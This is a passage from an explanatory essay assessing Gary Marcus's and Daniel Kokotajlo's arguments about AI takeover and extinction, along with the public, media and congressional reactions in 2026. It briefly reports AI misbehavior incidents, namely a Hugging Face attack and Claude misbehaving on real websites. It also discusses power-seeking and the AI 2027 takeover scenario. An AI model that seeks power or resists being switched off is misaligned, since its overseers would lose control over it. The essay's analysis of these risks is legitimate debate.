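The evidence supports Marcus on the second point, at least for current models. The Hugging Face attack and Claude's misbehavior on real websites are weak evidence of a lasting plan to take over, and nobody has found a clearer case. Kokotajlo would reply that an AI with a mundane goal can still seek power because power helps it achieve that goal.

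The summer's incidents support Marcus on unplugging in the short run. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, so people could still stop the systems once they noticed a problem. Kokotajlo agrees that stopping them is easy today, but he is warning about a time when people depend on AIs too much to switch them off.

Marcus is strongest on the fourth point, and nothing that happened in the autumn bears directly on it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether everyone would die. Marcus complains that such people imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work. That complaint doesn't fit *AI 2027*, in which people hand over control peacefully and the AI kills them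 later with biological weapons and drones. He could still fairly say that a scenario's plot doesn't explain how an AI would find and kill every survivor.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three points has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it. The chance of a takeover by 2030 is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If a takeover has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone by that date, the chance of extinction is only 2.5 percent. The fourth point is therefore a strong objection to a headline about extinction and to Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies. It is a much weaker objection to "all humans dead or something similarly bad", because permanent loss of control would also qualify.

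Marcus's title is also a weaker claim than it seems, since someone could agree with it and still think that AI will probably end in disaster by 2050. When the book came out, his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss". In another post that September, he called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies disconcerting and plausible, but disagreed about the timing.

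In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall quotes that post and agrees that the insiders know little about the fields through which AI would have to cause extinction. He compares their probabilities to late-night talk in a college dormitory. Kokotajlo's record gives this some support, since his 2021 essay predicted technology better than it predicted factories or politics. That is a reason to treat his 70 percent estimate as less certain, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

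Jerry Kaplan, another critic, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the real risks lie elsewhere. Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published his reasons for doubting the danger. Alexander (2026) conceded the point about debates in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. In November, Pinker published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

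### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people first thought that Anthropic was advertising. The company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Richard Seymour argued in the Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they are also saying that it deserves a massive share of society's resources. Tenbarge wrote of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, makes a related charge of regulatory capture, in which a company helps write rules that suit it.

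Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his equity vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But Previty reports that he still owns equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if people came to see AI as more powerful. That equity would probably lose value under the ban he suggested, however, so greed is a poor explanation for the thread as a whole. Kokotajlo, who risked his own equity when he left OpenAI, has a similar defense.

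Hubinger's post would also be a strange advertisement. Companies about to go public usually try to keep out of the news any statement that their product may kill everyone and that they have no plan to prevent it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took the post as closer to a threat.

Marcus has a better version of the criticism, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks many of the insiders are sincere, but that their warnings have still made the leading companies richer and more powerful by persuading investors that the technology matters. Proving Coxon's good faith wouldn't refute this. The claim is hard to test, since investors had plenty of other reasons to put money into AI, including revenue that grew faster than most forecasters expected. If Marcus is right, the warnings may have had a bad effect, but they could still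 be true.

### Do they distract from present harms?

Seymour and Marcus both say that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Philip Ball makes a similar case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

Attention to superintelligence doesn't seem to have reduced public concern about ordinary harms much, though it does take up Senate time that could be spent on issues like electricity prices. Americans were already unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centers, and Lichtenberg thinks this unhappiness helped Coxon's warning spread.

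In October, Marcus told Fox Business that he expected AI to cause deaths and that it wasn't enough for the companies to police themselves (Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Independent inspectors with legal powers would help with both the harms he worries about and those that worry Kokotajlo. Other measures would address only one set of harms. Tracking the world's AI chips, as Kokotajlo proposes, would do nothing about a hospital's biased software, for instance.

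### Could they encourage violence?

In the spring of 2026 a man attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, which got no further than the driveway gate. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay from the following month, reports that he carried a letter about his intentions, along with other writings that described AI companies as driving humanity toward near-certain extinction. The essay observes that this belief isn't very far from what some leading figures in the field say.

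The worry is understandable, because a listener who believes that a handful of people will soon kill everyone may find ordinary politics too slow. One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, and an idea can be dangerous and still be correct. People warned about nuclear war for decades, and many of them worked for treaties.

Violence also wouldn't stop the development of advanced AI, because several companies in at least two countries are building it. Attacking one executive would make it harder to get the government action and international agreements that Kokotajlo and Coxon both ask for. Still, the way speakers phrase their warnings can make a difference. "We will all die" leaves a frightened person with nothing to do, whereas Coxon's thread ends by asking researchers to call for different conditions. The 70 percent figure, given on its own on *The Daily Show*, was closer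 to "We will all die" than to Coxon's request, at least in the clips that newspapers quoted.

### What the public thinks

It is hard to say whether all this changed anyone's mind about extinction. *On AI Doom* says surveys from before September showed that most people worried more about the economy, or about people's ability to think for themselves, than about human survival. It also predicted that extinction would become a top political issue within a year, and the issue reached the Senate about four months later.

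The polls in Lichtenberg's account of September are about data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said it wasn't a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found at least 71 percent opposed to a data center in their area. People can hold these views without believing that AI will kill anyone. To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction before and after September 8, and view counts can't replace those answers.

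### The political response

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Ramkumar warned that agreeing on the need for rules was much easier than agreeing on the rules, even within each party.

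A few weeks later, *The Daily Show* played a clip in which Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American (The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction*). His remark illustrates how fear of AI can lead a politician to support, as well as oppose, the race that Kokotajlo and Coxon both want to prevent.

On September 29 President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed an agreement described as "morally binding". Welch (2026), in *'The Daily Show' Slams Trump's 'Morally Binding' AI Agreement*, reports that the show's host that week joked that the phrase proved everyone was doomed. The joke has a serious point, because a promise without penalties does little about the competitive pressure that worries Kokotajlo.

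Members of Congress had proposed stronger measures but hadn't passed them. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that there were three major proposals by December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI improves. It comes closest to what Kokotajlo wants America to do before it approaches China.

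No evidence connects any of this to Kokotajlo's March segment. Coxon's posts, the summer's break-ins and the anger over data centers are much more likely causes.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028, but Kokotajlo's team expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers before the end of 2027.
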